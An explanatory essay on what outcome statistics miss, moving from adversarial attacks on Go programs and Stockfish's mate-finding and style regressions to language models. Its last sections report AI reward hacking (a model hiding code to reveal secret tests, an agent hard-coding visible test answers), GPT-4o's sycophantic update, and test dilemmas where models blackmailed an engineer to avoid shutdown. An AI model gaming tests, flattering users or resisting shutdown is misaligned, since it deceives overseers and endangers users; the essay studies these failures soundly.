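Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was Wu's continuing training on positions from known attacks. Another was a contest of nine rounds, in which they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained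 new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
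| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then could not recapture, because a rule against repeating positions forbade it.

After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained one almost never won when KataGo searched more deeply. But training that adversary had taken less than 5% of the computing power spent on KataGo. In each round, KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings but not the general idea, which a novice can learn from a short explanation.

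The vision transformer's losses show that the older type of network is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably another, since an opponent with the same strength and the same way of thinking gives a program little reason to explore. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, but in the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing power, MADRID, which trains no adversary and instead searches for situations that a program handles badly. This would make weaknesses easier to find, though developers would still have to remove them.

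These results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the spinning-top picture, in which every player on a higher level beats every player on a lower one. KataGo beats professionals and amateurs beat the adversary, but the adversary beats KataGo. Even if a weak specialist can beat one strong program, strong programs may still form few cycles among themselves, as Czarnecki and colleagues found in their samples.

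Chess engines may be harder to exploit than Go programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo became harder to beat as it searched more. Stockfish relies on search much more heavily than programs like KataGo and AlphaZero. In its 2017 match against AlphaZero, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. This is a reason to expect fewer easily found exploits in chess, but only an attack on Stockfish could test that.

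### What other opponents add, and what they cost

Stockfish has improved against rival engines as well as in its own tests, which would not have happened if its patches had mainly exploited older versions of Stockfish. In TCEC finals, it lost to Houdini 23–25 in 2013, then beat newer versions of Houdini 54.5–45.5 in 2016 and 59–41 in 2018. Leela Chess Zero, a very different engine, won two finals against Stockfish in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish has won all twelve finals since then.

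Independent rating lists also show that Stockfish is strong against other opponents and from unusual starting positions. CCRL, a group of volunteers, runs games between engines from many different developers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 ± 9 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Only the engine Reckless was higher, at 4101 ± 8. In Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces, Stockfish led Reckless by 3829 to 3822, with error margins of 5 points each. Both gaps are too small to show which engine is stronger. These lists also cannot confirm every Elo point that Stockfish gained in self-play.

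A rating list may also miss a fault that most engines share, because playing varied opponents exposes a weakness only if at least one of them can exploit it. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were all vulnerable to the ring attack, and a tournament between them would have given little sign of it.

Small matches against many opponents are also easy to misread. In *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, Kovaci ran a version of Stockfish 13 against 50 opponents in July 2026, with 40 games against each. It scored between 34% and 78%, mostly because the opponents differed in strength. But it scored 34% against one build of the engine Caissa and 46% against another build of the same version, and the two builds should play equally well. Kovaci attributed that gap to noise. The margin of error for 40 games is about 10 percentage points.

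Using other opponents to judge a patch takes many more games than self-play. In a direct match, every game compares the new version with the old one. With outside opponents, both versions have to play them, so each gets half the games, and the difference between their scores contains the errors of both. If a direct match of N games has a standard error of σ/√N, the standard error with outside opponents is

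√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

With twice the error, the same precision takes four times as many games, so a margin of ±1 Elo needs about 412,000 games instead of the 103,000 that a direct match needs. A developer who wanted that precision against each of eight opponents separately would need 3.3 million games.

Developers could avoid replaying the old version by reusing its earlier score, but then a patch that weakens the engine could pass. Grant described this problem in *SPRT when not used for self testing* while planning tests for the engine Ethereal. Suppose Ethereal is 50 Elo weaker than its opponents, and a patch passes a test for narrowing the gap to 45. The patch may have gained 30 Elo, leaving a gap of 20. If the next test is for narrowing the gap from 45 to 40, a patch that loses 10 Elo, widening the real gap to 30, will still pass. Grant would therefore have to measure the gap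 again after every success. In self-play, the two versions are equal by definition if the patch does nothing, so the baseline never needs measuring.

Grant also asked what to do if a patch passed against two opponents and failed against a third. Another developer, Sven Schüle, suggested combining all the results into one calculation. This gives a clear answer, but it can hide the differences between opponents that the extra games were meant to reveal.

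Self-play tends to exaggerate gains, which also reduces the number of games a test needs. If a patch gains 3 Elo against the old version but only 2 against other engines, the smaller gain takes 2.25 times as many games to detect with the same confidence. Combined with the factor of four, the test against other engines needs nine times as many games. It therefore makes sense for a project that tests thousands of patches to use self-play for each patch and test only complete versions against other engines.

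## What can get worse while the win rate holds?

Testing against more opponents still misses anything that doesn't change the score. A win in 12 moves and a win in 60 both count as one point, so a patch that makes an engine slower to finish a won game doesn't lower its test score. A patch can also worsen a feature that users value but test games never use, or cause a mistake in positions that test games rarely reach.

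Testers stop many games early to save computing time, so the engines often don't play them to the end. Next Chess Move (2025), which plays each development version of Stockfish against an older release, scores a game as a loss for an engine that has rated its own position at least 600 centipawns behind for three moves in a row. This rule should rarely change a result, because a lead of 100 centipawns already gives a 50% chance of winning. But the leading engine gets the full point whether or not it could have found the checkmate.

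### A simplification that hurt the search for mates

A forced mate is a sequence of moves that ends in checkmate whatever the opponent plays. In August 2025 a Stockfish patch made the engine worse at finding forced mates, but the decline did not show up in the test games.

The patch, by Michael Chaly, simplified a shortcut called ProbCut. The engine tries promising captures in a shallower search, and if one turns out well enough, it skips the full search of that position. Chaly removed a condition that had excluded remembered captures that appeared to lose material in a quick count of the exchanges. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1758* (2025) records that the patch passed the more lenient non-regression test at both speeds. In 80,022 long games, the patched engine won 20,652 and lost 20,492, an estimated gain of 0.7 ± 1.1 Elo.

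Six days later the team removed the patch. Robert Nurnberg explained in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1306* (2025) that it "unfortunately hurts mate finding efficiency". He also left a comment in the code to warn anyone considering the same simplification.

Part of the fault turned out to be in ProbCut, which was searching deeper than intended. Joost VandeVondele merged a fix on 2 September, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250902-1834* (2025). With that fix in place, Chaly's simplification no longer lowered the number of mates found, and Shawn Xu restored it on 6 September. He reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250906-0555* (2025) that the restored version won 9,726 long games, lost 9,523, and found 3,490 of 6,554 forced mates.

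The game tests in August correctly showed no appreciable loss of playing strength over 216,182 games. The developers discovered the harm only because they were also counting mates.

### How the mate counts work

The 6,554 positions come from a public test suite in *matetrack*, by VandeVondele (vondele), and range from mate in 1 to mate in 126. By default, the engine can search up to a million positions per problem. The program then counts how many mates the engine found and how many of those were the shortest known.

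The program also checks the line of play that the engine displays with each mate. A line is bad if it is too short or too long, contains an illegal move, allows a draw or does not end in checkmate. In a sample run limited to 10,000 positions per problem, Stockfish 16 found 524 mates and displayed 600 bad lines. A bad line would not make the engine lose a game if its first move was right, but it could mislead someone using the engine to study the position.

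The team has gradually added such checks to the automated tests that run when someone changes the code:

- In June 2024, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240615-1006* (2024) records, it began checking the displayed mates in 2,000 positions.
- In September 2025 it added runs on four processor threads. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1845* (2025) notes that their results vary from run to run but may expose faults that a single thread would not.
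- In March 2026 it added 61 very short mates to test a command that tells the engine to search for a mate. The accompanying repair had no effect on play, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026).
- In May 2026 it added a run in the mode that displays several candidate moves at once, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0947* (2026) reports.

These runs mainly check that the mates Stockfish displays are correct. An engine could pass most of them while finding fewer mates than before, so the developers also compare the total number of mates found.

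One repair of this kind slightly weakened the engine. In June 2026 Nurnberg made Stockfish display a complete line for every mate when it shows several candidate moves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260609-1736* (2026) records that the patch failed its long non-regression test after 890,520 games, with 224,168 wins and 225,282 losses, an estimated loss of 0.4 ± 0.3 Elo. Perhaps the extra data slowed the engine slightly. The team merged the patch anyway. Test games never use this mode, so they could not have shown the benefit.

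### Fewer mates from a stronger engine

Stockfish's total fell for months after the case of August 2025. All of these counts used a million positions per problem:

| Version tested | Mates found | Shortest mates found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, simplification restored | 3,490 | 2,429 |
| October 2025 | 3,337 | 2,407 |
| May 2026 | 3,040 | 2,224 |
| Early August 2026 | 3,098 | 2,150 |
| Late August 2026, before Nurnberg's patch | 3,202 | 2,263 |
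| Late August 2026, after Nurnberg's patch | 3,700 | 2,457 |

The May figures come from a note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260517-1844* (2026) about a patch that stopped Stockfish from losing a mate it had already found. By May, the engine was finding 13% fewer mates than in September, although its lead in progress matches had grown during the autumn. The cause could be many patches that each made the engine miss a few more mates but still passed their game tests.

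Nurnberg's patch of 24 August 2026 reversed the decline on this suite by making the engine skip fewer moves when a mate seemed near. But Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) shows that on 280 older problems, all with mates of 10 to 21 moves, the number of mates found fell from 165 to 128, while the number of shortest mates rose from 24 to 31. Guy Vreuls's patch two weeks earlier had a similar but smaller effect. According to Next Chess Move, the engine found 57 more mates in the large suite and nine fewer among the 280.

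The two suites may disagree because the new search favours short mates. For the 61 shortest mates, Nurnberg's version needed to search only a twentieth as many positions as before. It played 111,234 long games, winning 28,827 and losing 28,702. A developer who looked only at the game results would have seen no change in mate finding, and one who looked at only one suite would have seen a clear gain or a clear loss, depending on the suite.

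### Testing mates at home

In September 2026, a test by forum member Uski, *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, seemed to show a much longer decline. Uski gave each engine 10 seconds on six processor cores to solve each of the 600 longest mates in VandeVondele's suite. Stockfish 11, from January 2020, found 288. Version 18 found 268, and version 19, by far the strongest player of the three, found 243. Huntsman, a program that specialises in mates, found 443.

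Uski attributed the decline to speed. On his computer, Stockfish 11 searched about 10 million positions a second and version 19 only 3.5 million, because a neural network takes longer to evaluate a position than the old hand-written rules. Another contributor argued that finding a mate depends on exact calculation, so better evaluation helps little. If they are right, the developers gave up some ability to find long mates in return for better judgement in ordinary positions, which wins far more games. Even if speed explains the decline, a user who waits 10 seconds still gets fewer mates from the newer version.

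A third contributor, Eelco de Groot, doubted that the difference was consistent, because an engine running on several threads gives different results each time. If we treat each engine's total as an independent sample, the difference between two totals has a margin of error of about 34 mates. The gap of 45 between versions 11 and 19 exceeds that, but neither gap involving version 18 does. Uski (2025), in *Stockfish patches 1.11*, had found a gap in the same direction with 500 positions, 411 against 389. That result is weak support, because it came from the same tester and was also within the margin of error.

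Test results also depend on how the search is limited. Uski (2026), in *Huntsman and Stockfish matetrack*, reported that Huntsman solved 96% of the full suite with 10 seconds per position but 71% when its search was limited to a million positions. Limiting the number of positions searched makes results repeatable on any computer, but it hides changes in speed, which show up only under a time limit, where results depend on the computer.

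Uski had raised a similar concern in 2016, in *Has SF 24.9. actually regression in mate finding?*, but later withdrew it. He tested two Stockfish versions on 100 positions with a mate in 10. The older version found 86 mates, 71 of them the shortest, and the newer one found 84, 65 of them the shortest. Jörg Oster replied that results vary when an engine runs on several threads, and gave two examples in which the patched engine found a mate faster. Uski then discovered that he had used a slow build of the program. He repeated the test, got "totally different results", added 250 positions and finally ran the engines on a single core. The patch seemed fine, and he apologised for concluding too early.

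### Mistakes too rare to move the score

An engine can take longer to checkmate its opponent without changing the result. Some faults do change results, but so rarely that they barely affect the score.

An older Stockfish patch deliberately skipped half of the engine's checks for repeated positions. These checks matter because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The engine ran faster, and its score in the test games was slightly negative but within the margin of error. One contributor thought the extra speed had partly made up for the missing checks. He said the team could never merge such a patch because it would occasionally make Stockfish blunder.

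The patch's author replied that he had looked through hundreds of test games and found only the shortest kind of repetition, in which each side moves a piece out and back. The patch still recognised this kind. He conceded that he had looked only at games between copies of Stockfish, and that longer cycles might be more common in human games. People who use the engine to analyse human games could therefore encounter the fault more often than the test results suggest.

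Stockfish's rule for repetitions had already caused similar trouble. To save time, the engine treated the first repetition of a position as a draw, so viewers of a live broadcast from the Australian Open saw good moves marked as errors. A patch to correct the rule narrowly failed its long test. Under the testing rules of the time, about 30% of harmless corrections would have failed.

An engine's rare mistakes can be large. In a position from Uski's thread of November 2025, White can force mate in five moves, but a development version of Stockfish rated the position as a draw after searching 205 million positions in 68 seconds. GNU Chess, a much weaker program, found the mate in less than a second. In a game, Stockfish's mistake could have turned a win into a draw. But the position looks like a composed puzzle, and test games might never include one like it.

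### What people mean by style

Everyone agrees that finding more mates is better, other things being equal, but users disagree about style. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) describes style as a player's recurring choices about openings, tactical themes, risk, exchanging pieces and converting an advantage. It also cites professionals who worry that play will become more uniform if everyone studies the moves engines recommend. Engine enthusiasts usually use "style" to mean aggression, which some define by sacrifices and others by attacks on the king. Trainers and casual players may care more about whether an engine plays like a human.

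Among the qualities that can get worse while the win rate holds, human-like play has the clearest measure. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, counted how often a program chose the move a person had played, using about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating levels. Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searches. An engine weakened this way may win about as many games as an amateur, but it makes its mistakes in different positions. Among 15 versions of Stockfish with different search limits, the strongest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players.

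McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a program called Maia on human games and had it choose moves without searching ahead. Each of its nine versions predicted human moves most accurately near the rating level of the games it had learned from. *Maia-2* (2024) also examined whether a model's predictions are coherent across skill levels, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also imitates how long people think and when they resign.

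A higher win rate can be a fault in a program like this. If a patch made the Maia for 1500-rated players beat those players 70% of the time, it would quickly pass a test like Fishtest's, but the program would no longer imitate them well.

### Measuring aggression

The best-known measure of aggression is the Engine Aggressiveness Score (EAS). Stefan Pohl, who runs an independent rating list, calculates it from finished games. *EAS-Tool V6.0* gives an engine points for winning with sacrifices, especially early ones, for winning quickly and for avoiding "bad draws". A bad draw is one agreed with many pieces still on the board, or one in which the engine had been ahead in material. Rebel Extreme, the top engine when Pohl released that version in September 2025, earned 46% of its points from sacrifices and 30% from short wins.

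The tool reports a sacrifice when the eventual winner was behind in material for eight half-moves in a row, without evaluating the position. In *Aggression Test*, a thread with posts by Chesskobra (2024), the engine developer Ed Schröder found a "queen sacrifice" in which the winner took back a queen on the ninth half-move. Pohl acknowledged the error but said a longer interval would miss many real sacrifices. Another developer, Christopher Whittington, objected that the tool also counts combinations that soon win the material back. A deep-searching engine finds more of these, so he expected the newest Stockfish to have the most false positives. He would count only sacrifices where the engine calculates that it will remain behind in material and still evaluates its position as better.

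Moves can be compared directly without defining aggression. Schröder (2025), in *BoCC*, had engines choose moves in 8,238 positions. Stockfish 17 and 17.1 agreed in 91% of them, but versions 14.1 and 17.1 agreed in only 48%. The agreement rate measures how much an engine's choices have changed but not in which direction, and many of the changes may be better moves.

### Do engines become duller as they get stronger?

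Pohl believes that most do. His figures for the engine Seer, posted in the thread *Seer 2.0.0* with its developer, McMonigle (2022), are a typical example:

| Version | Rating | Wins with a sacrifice | Short wins | Bad draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seer 2.3 | 3367 | 16.8% | 23.6% | 25.6% |
| Seer 2.4 | 3444 | 12.9% | 19.5% | 27.3% |
| Seer 2.5 | 3526 | 11.6% | 16.6% | 28.9% |

Seer gained 159 points while every measure of aggression got worse. Schröder agreed with Pohl and suggested that neural networks improve by becoming more balanced. Pohl found an even larger drop in the engine Revenge, which used a sacrifice in 31% of its wins in version 1.0 but only 13% in version 3.0. He gave these figures in a discussion with Kulju (2024), in *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool*.

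Uri Blass objected to measuring sacrifices as a percentage of wins. Suppose an engine wins one game in 100, with a sacrifice, and an improved version wins ten, two of them with sacrifices. The improved version wins more games by sacrificing, but its percentage falls from 100 to 20. This probably does not explain Seer's decline, because version 2.5 would have needed 45% more wins than version 2.3 to have as many sacrificial wins per game, and it scored lower overall, 49.4% against 54.0%.

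McMonigle's objection is harder to answer. Pohl tests each engine against opponents of about its own strength, so a stronger version meets stronger opponents, which make fewer of the mistakes that let a sacrifice work. Seer might therefore sacrifice less often without having changed its approach. Testing all three versions against the same opponents would help separate the two explanations. One forum member who compared Revenge's games against common opponents from the same openings still found version 1.0 more aggressive, but he gave no counts. Frank Quisinsky, who thought avoiding quick losses was half of what makes an engine aggressive, saw no decline in Revenge's aggression.

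An engine can become stronger without becoming cautious. In Schröder's tests, Stockfish 17.1 won about 24% of its victories with sacrifices, while most engines not tuned for aggression were near 2%. Even if Whittington is right about false positives, they would have to be very common to explain a gap that large. Adam Kulju, Patricia's developer, reported that one early version of the engine was 50 Elo stronger than his previous engine but much less aggressive. After changes aimed at style, its EAS tripled with no change in strength.

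### Tuning for style

Kulju used the EAS to guide Patricia's development much as Stockfish's team uses game results. In *Patricia Chess Engine*, he explains that he retrained one of its networks on 50 million aggressive positions, and that the program gives itself a bonus for being behind in material. In *Patricia*, Pohl measured an experimental version from August 2026 at 70 rating points below the standard version, with a 17% higher EAS, and called this "a very good deal". Fishtest would quickly reject a patch that lost so much strength.

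Developers can also overfit to a measure of style. In the thread *Question for Stefan about his EAS tool*, Jonathan Rosenthal warned that rewarding the score could make an engine less aggressive. To avoid bad draws, Patricia might put too much effort into its endgames. A penalty for short draws might also discourage a risky sacrifice when perpetual check is the engine's only escape if the attack fails.

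A sacrifice can also look aggressive without being good. In *Patricia 2.0* (2024), a user showed a game that Patricia lost in 17 moves to a program rated about 2000. Kulju explained that the engine had not detected the coming checkmate in time and had made some "sacrifices". They would not have raised Patricia's EAS, which counts sacrifices only in games the engine wins.

### When a change of style is a regression

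A change of style is a regression for people who can no longer use the engine for what they wanted. If Stockfish sacrifices less often, someone who wants an attacking sparring partner may lose a great deal, but someone checking whether a move is sound loses nothing as long as the engine's evaluations are at least as accurate as before. The developer of the engine RubiChess compared the EAS to making horses race on two legs because humans do. Pohl (2024) accepted the human standard because humans watch the games, and described the score as a measure of entertainment.

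How well a style of play scores also depends on the opponent. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that often sacrifices material for a long-term advantage. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans but only about 2299 against engines, which were better at refuting unsound attacks. The two ratings come from different groups of players, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is almost 600 points. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games considered it useful for preparing openings, and one found it more enjoyable to play against than a normal engine. Tuning it only by matches against engines would probably have removed some of what they liked.

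Some users want different contests instead of a style score. In the thread started by Jouni, Blass, who dislikes Stockfish's focus on Elo, proposed that engines play with a rook missing and that the one that wins faster get the point. He suspected that some old versions of Stockfish would do better than the current one. His contest would still judge engines by outcome, but the result would depend on qualities that ordinary test games don't measure.

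Developers who want to protect a style have to choose a measure and decide how much decline they will accept, as Stockfish's developers do informally with mates. Otherwise users may have to keep the old version, if they can get it. According to Pohl in 2024, the only way to get Revenge 1.0 was to buy version 3.0 and email the author for the older one.

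## What have outcome statistics missed in language models and agents?

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also count results before they release a new version. A chess engine is built to win, and the rules decide who won, but the results counted for a language model usually stand in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests, which stand in for working code. A new version can therefore score higher and still be worse at what its developers wanted it to do.

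### Tests, users and votes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, usually automatic. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The scoring program then runs tests that failed before the original fix, which should now pass, and tests that passed before it, which should still pass.

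Benchmarks share some weaknesses with the old chess test suites. A model may already know the answers. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and it found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In another review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions. Nolot's chess suite had the same fault, since it would have failed an engine for finding a stronger knight move than his.

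In an A/B test, a developer gives one version to some users and another to others, then compares how the two groups respond, for example how often they press a thumbs-up button. This is the closest equivalent to a Fishtest match, because chance evens out over many trials. With 100,000 independent ratings of each version and approval near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.44 percentage points. More ratings make the measurement of approval more precise, but they can't show whether users were right to approve.

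Suppose a new version of a model is more agreeable than the last. In 95% of conversations this does no harm and raises approval by 1 point. In the other 5%, the user is about to make a serious mistake, the model encourages it, and approval rises by 5 points because people like agreement. Average approval rises by 1.2 points. The harm here raises the score, whereas a chess patch that throws away one game in a thousand lowers it, even if the loss is too small to detect.

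Leaderboards built from votes compare language models much as chess rating lists compare engines. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula of the same form as Elo's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real site, submitting several versions also gave an advantage, even when the models were identical.

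If the models are identical, the advantage comes entirely from selection bias. The highest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so with a standard error of 10 points, luck would add about 15. A gain of 100 points would then have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters liked the versions. A second round of votes on the chosen version would remove the luck, as Fishtest's second round does, but not the advantage of having picked the version that best suits Arena's voters, who correspond to the opening book in engine testing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, which may reveal little about performance on long tasks with serious consequences.

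### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, good results led OpenAI to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

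OpenAI had checked the update with offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions without involving real users, and with separate safety tests. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

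By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Developers suspected the same kind of interaction among the Stockfish patches of 2020. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too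 much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI used the same kind of user rating twice, as a training reward and as evidence in the A/B test. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them more, and the model then scores better in an A/B test that counts those ratings. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion, because the ratings would have had the same bias.

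OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

Willison (2025), commenting on the second account, thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI let its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That may be right, but knowing that the release went badly makes it easy to blame the decision too much. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of earlier updates that felt slightly off to a tester but caused no trouble. If there were many, a rule of blocking every such update would have held back a lot of harmless ones. The testers noticed something the statistics missed, but one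 case can't show how reliable their impressions are. The fault became obvious only after two days of public use, and that evidence also came from results.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor. Researchers have compared coding agents' test results with human judgement of the same work. In the first of two such studies, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the human programmers' tests for those tasks 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then read 15 of the agent's code changes and found that none was good enough to merge without further work.

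Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems. One did not correctly implement the main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a task. Four patches are far too few to estimate how often passing code is usable, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

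METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were written by AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

METR therefore measured the models against the human rate, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, scores based on the maintainers' verdicts averaged 24 points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Judging from the counts, the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR concluded that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the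 passing patches.

The maintainers rejected some of the code because it was untidy or ignored a project's conventions. They rejected other code because it broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found signs that the share of code the maintainers accepted was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when it counted only models that had been the best of their time.

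The reviewers judged the finished code without looking at the steps the agent took to produce it, so they gave a fuller judgement of the result, and the study doesn't test process-based evaluation. It does show how noisy expert judgement can be, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted. SWE-bench Verified tests patches but doesn't include a code review. Stockfish uses both, and its maintainers have an easier task than the study's reviewers because test games have already measured a patch's strength before they review its code.

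### Reward hacking

A patch may pass its tests and fail review simply because the tests were incomplete. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. The Go program that beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early did something similar, winning under the computer rules without playing well. A chess engine in a test match has few ways to do this, since it can only return a move and other software checks whether the move is legal. A coding agent can search files, run programs and sometimes use the internet, any of which may let it find the answers.

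In June 2026 reward hacking made one of the best-known measurements of AI ability almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

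| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, whereas a disagreement about how to score a few chess games would hardly change an estimate based on 100,000 of them. No one could tell from the pass counts alone which runs were honest.

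Telling a model not to cheat may make little difference. In a 2025 experiment by METR, whose figures Rogero reproduces, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 70% when it was told not to, and in 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure the problem without having to catch a model in the act. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each task had two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the first, which checked every feature separately. The second set, hidden from the agent, checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both at once. Their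 measure is

reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

Every leading agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. For the agent Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three search strategies tested. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. In the most blatant case, the agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run. It wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

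Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that honestly builds each feature but can't make them work together gets the same gap as one that memorises the tests. This may explain why they found larger gaps for weaker models, while a study by the coding company Cursor found that newer models mostly cheated more. Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often, although their methods have become more sophisticated. Whatever causes the gap, a developer who sees only the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works.

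### Training on cases like the test

A developer can create a similar gap by training a model on cases that resemble the test. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time.

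*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to train this behaviour away, using three dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had not misbehaved, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

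Anthropic also ran automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, and training on near-copies of that test did not reduce misbehaviour in them. The test results alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike those dilemmas it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

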